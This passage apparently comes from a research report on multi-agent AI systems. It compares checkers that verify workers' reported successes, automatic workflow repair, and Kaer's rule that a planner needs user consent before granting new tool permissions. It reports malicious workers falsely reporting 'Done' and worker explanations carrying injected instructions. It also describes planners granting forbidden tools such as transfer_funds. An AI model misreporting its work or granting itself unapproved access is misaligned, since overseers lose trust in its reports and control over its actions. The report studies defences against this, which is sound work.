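The planner's mistake was common, but correcting it with the check raised the success rate on complete tasks only from 21.7% to 25.0%. The gain was small mostly because of the workers' limits. Robots often failed to pick up the right object, and repeated attempts used up the time for later subgoals. Even a version with the correct subgoals and perfect information about the robot's progress completed only 29.6% of tasks.

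The checks can mistake an unfinished subgoal for a finished one, or a finished one for an unfinished one. In separate tests on saved images, Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly identified 96.6% of unfinished subgoals but only 59.4% of finished ones. It rarely let the system move on too early, but it often required work that the robot had already done. GPT-6 Astra was more balanced, correctly identifying 86.4% of unfinished subgoals and 71.1% of finished ones.

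Repeating finished work wastes a robot's time, but in the shop it could mean paying a second refund. The harness should therefore block a second refund for the same order, regardless of the checker's result.

A worker's own report can't reliably replace a separate check. One system in LADDER used movement tools that verified their own results, but still wrongly marked 16.2% of its subgoals as complete. Mallick and colleagues found a similar problem in software workers. Kaer normally accepts any report of success. When a malicious worker in one test skipped its subtask and reported "Done", the system finished with an incorrect answer in 34% of trials with GPT-5.6 Sol.

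Having a model check each reported success against the subtask's instructions prevented nearly all the failures caused by skipped work. In runs without a malicious worker, the check made little difference with the two GPT-5.6 models. It helped more with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose workers often reported faulty results as successes. With that model, the number of runs that completed their task rose from 29 to 38 out of 70.

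Such a check could catch a refund worker that reports a payment it never made. It would not catch failure B, because the subtask was to refund the order and the worker did so. It also would not reliably catch failure A, since the customer received the money. To detect these errors, the checker also has to compare each action with the rules, and it has to check a refund before the worker issues it.

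### Repairing the system after a failure

After a run fails, a developer can change the planner's prompt, the workers or the connections between them to keep the same error from recurring. Ma and colleagues tested how well software can make such repairs. They built a team of four model-based agents, each responsible for one stage of the repair, and gave it the failed runs in AgentFail and each workflow's configuration.

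In some versions, the team also received human-written labels identifying the node where the error began, or both the node and the cause. Ma and colleagues then reran the repaired workflows on test inputs they had previously handled successfully, to check for side effects.

| Information given to the repair team | Failures repaired (%) | Earlier successes that now failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed run and configuration only | 16.3 | 13.9 |
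| Location of the error as well | 34.9 | 8.4 |
| Location and cause as well | 66.8 | 2.8 |

Without guidance, the repairs fixed about one in six failures and broke about one in seven of the inputs that had worked. With guidance on both the location and the cause of the failure, repairs were four times as successful and broke 80% fewer working inputs.

The 66.8% depends on labels that a developer often won't have. Ma and colleagues' automatic methods identify the location with 65.8% accuracy and then the cause with 45.6% accuracy. If both rates hold, diagnosis would get both right in about 30% of failures and only the location right in another 36%. Applying the table's repair rates to each group gives an overall success rate of about 38%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes a wrong diagnosis does no more harm than none.

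Faults in how the parts of a workflow fit together, including improper task decomposition, were harder to repair than most faults within a single agent and took more attempts. The team could often fix wrongly formatted output without guidance, but it was much less successful at fixing poorly designed prompts when it did not know the cause. Bad plans are therefore among the errors where a good diagnosis matters most. Some repairs also failed because the team kept pursuing the wrong explanation or because the platform did not allow the necessary change.

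Suppose the shop repairs failure B by adding "check the order's age before any refund" to the planner's prompt. A test on a 45-day-old order would show whether the system now refuses the refund. The shop would also need to test orders that it should refund, in case the planner has started refusing those too.

### Permissions when the plan changes

A planner can also get around enforcement by repairing its plan during a run. If the refund worker reports that it has no tool for the job, a planner that controls permissions might give it `transfer_funds`. Kaer, published in November 2026, has a rule against this.

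At the start of a task, the user chooses the capabilities that the system may use. Call this set U. For subtask j, let Tⱼ be the capabilities that the plan grants to the worker, and Xⱼ any extra ones that the user has approved for that worker and subtask. The harness accepts a revised plan only if

Tⱼ ⊆ U ∪ Xⱼ, for every subtask j

Each worker must also be able to provide the capabilities that the plan grants it. Xⱼ is empty until the user approves something, and the approval does not carry over if the planner reassigns the subtask. If the user refuses, the harness rejects the change and does not let the planner propose it again for the same failure.

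The rule requires consent only for new permissions outside U. If U contains the shop's three permitted tools and the planner has given the refund worker only `send_message`, the planner can add `issue_refund` without asking but must ask before adding `transfer_funds`.

Consent protects the shop only if the user has the authority to give it. In failure C, Kaer could ask the employee to approve `transfer_funds`, but the shop made the rule and the employee may have no right to waive it. The shop should send that request to someone who has the authority to waive the rule.

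Kaer also limits how workers can influence a revision. When a worker fails, the planner receives only the failure conditions chosen from the fixed list and any the gateway recorded. It does not read the worker's explanation, which could contain malicious instructions. The planner can then add subtasks, or rerun, reword, remove or reassign unfinished ones. It can also change the permissions and dependencies of unfinished subtasks, but it cannot alter completed ones.

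Mallick and colleagues tested this design on 14 tasks that required a change of plan. They ran each task five times normally and ran 820 more trials with one malicious worker. The table compares Kaer with a version of Kaer that accepts free-text explanations and with two existing systems, ControlValve and Magentic-One, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. ControlValve sets which workers may act, and in what order, before the run, while Magentic-One has no special defences.

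| System | Ordinary runs completed (%) | Attacks blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3 | 92.3 |
| Kaer with free-text explanations | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| ControlValve | 54.3 | 69.8 |
| Magentic-One | 91.4 | 35.0 |

Kaer blocked the most attacks but completed far fewer ordinary runs than Magentic-One. Most of the tasks Kaer failed depended on details discovered during the run, such as where data was stored, which a fixed list of conditions cannot convey. The drop in completed runs from banning free text is less clear than the table suggests, because with the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra, Kaer completed 65.7% of ordinary runs and the free-text version 60.0%. These trials tested protection against malicious workers, so they don't show how often the consent rule would stop an honest planner from granting a forbidden tool.

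One of Kaer's failures closely resembles failure B. The task was to summarise a month of customer complaints, some in a mailbox and the rest in a document store. The first plan did not cover all the necessary sources. Every worker completed its subtask and reported success. Kaer revises a plan only after a subtask fails, so the planner never reconsidered this one.
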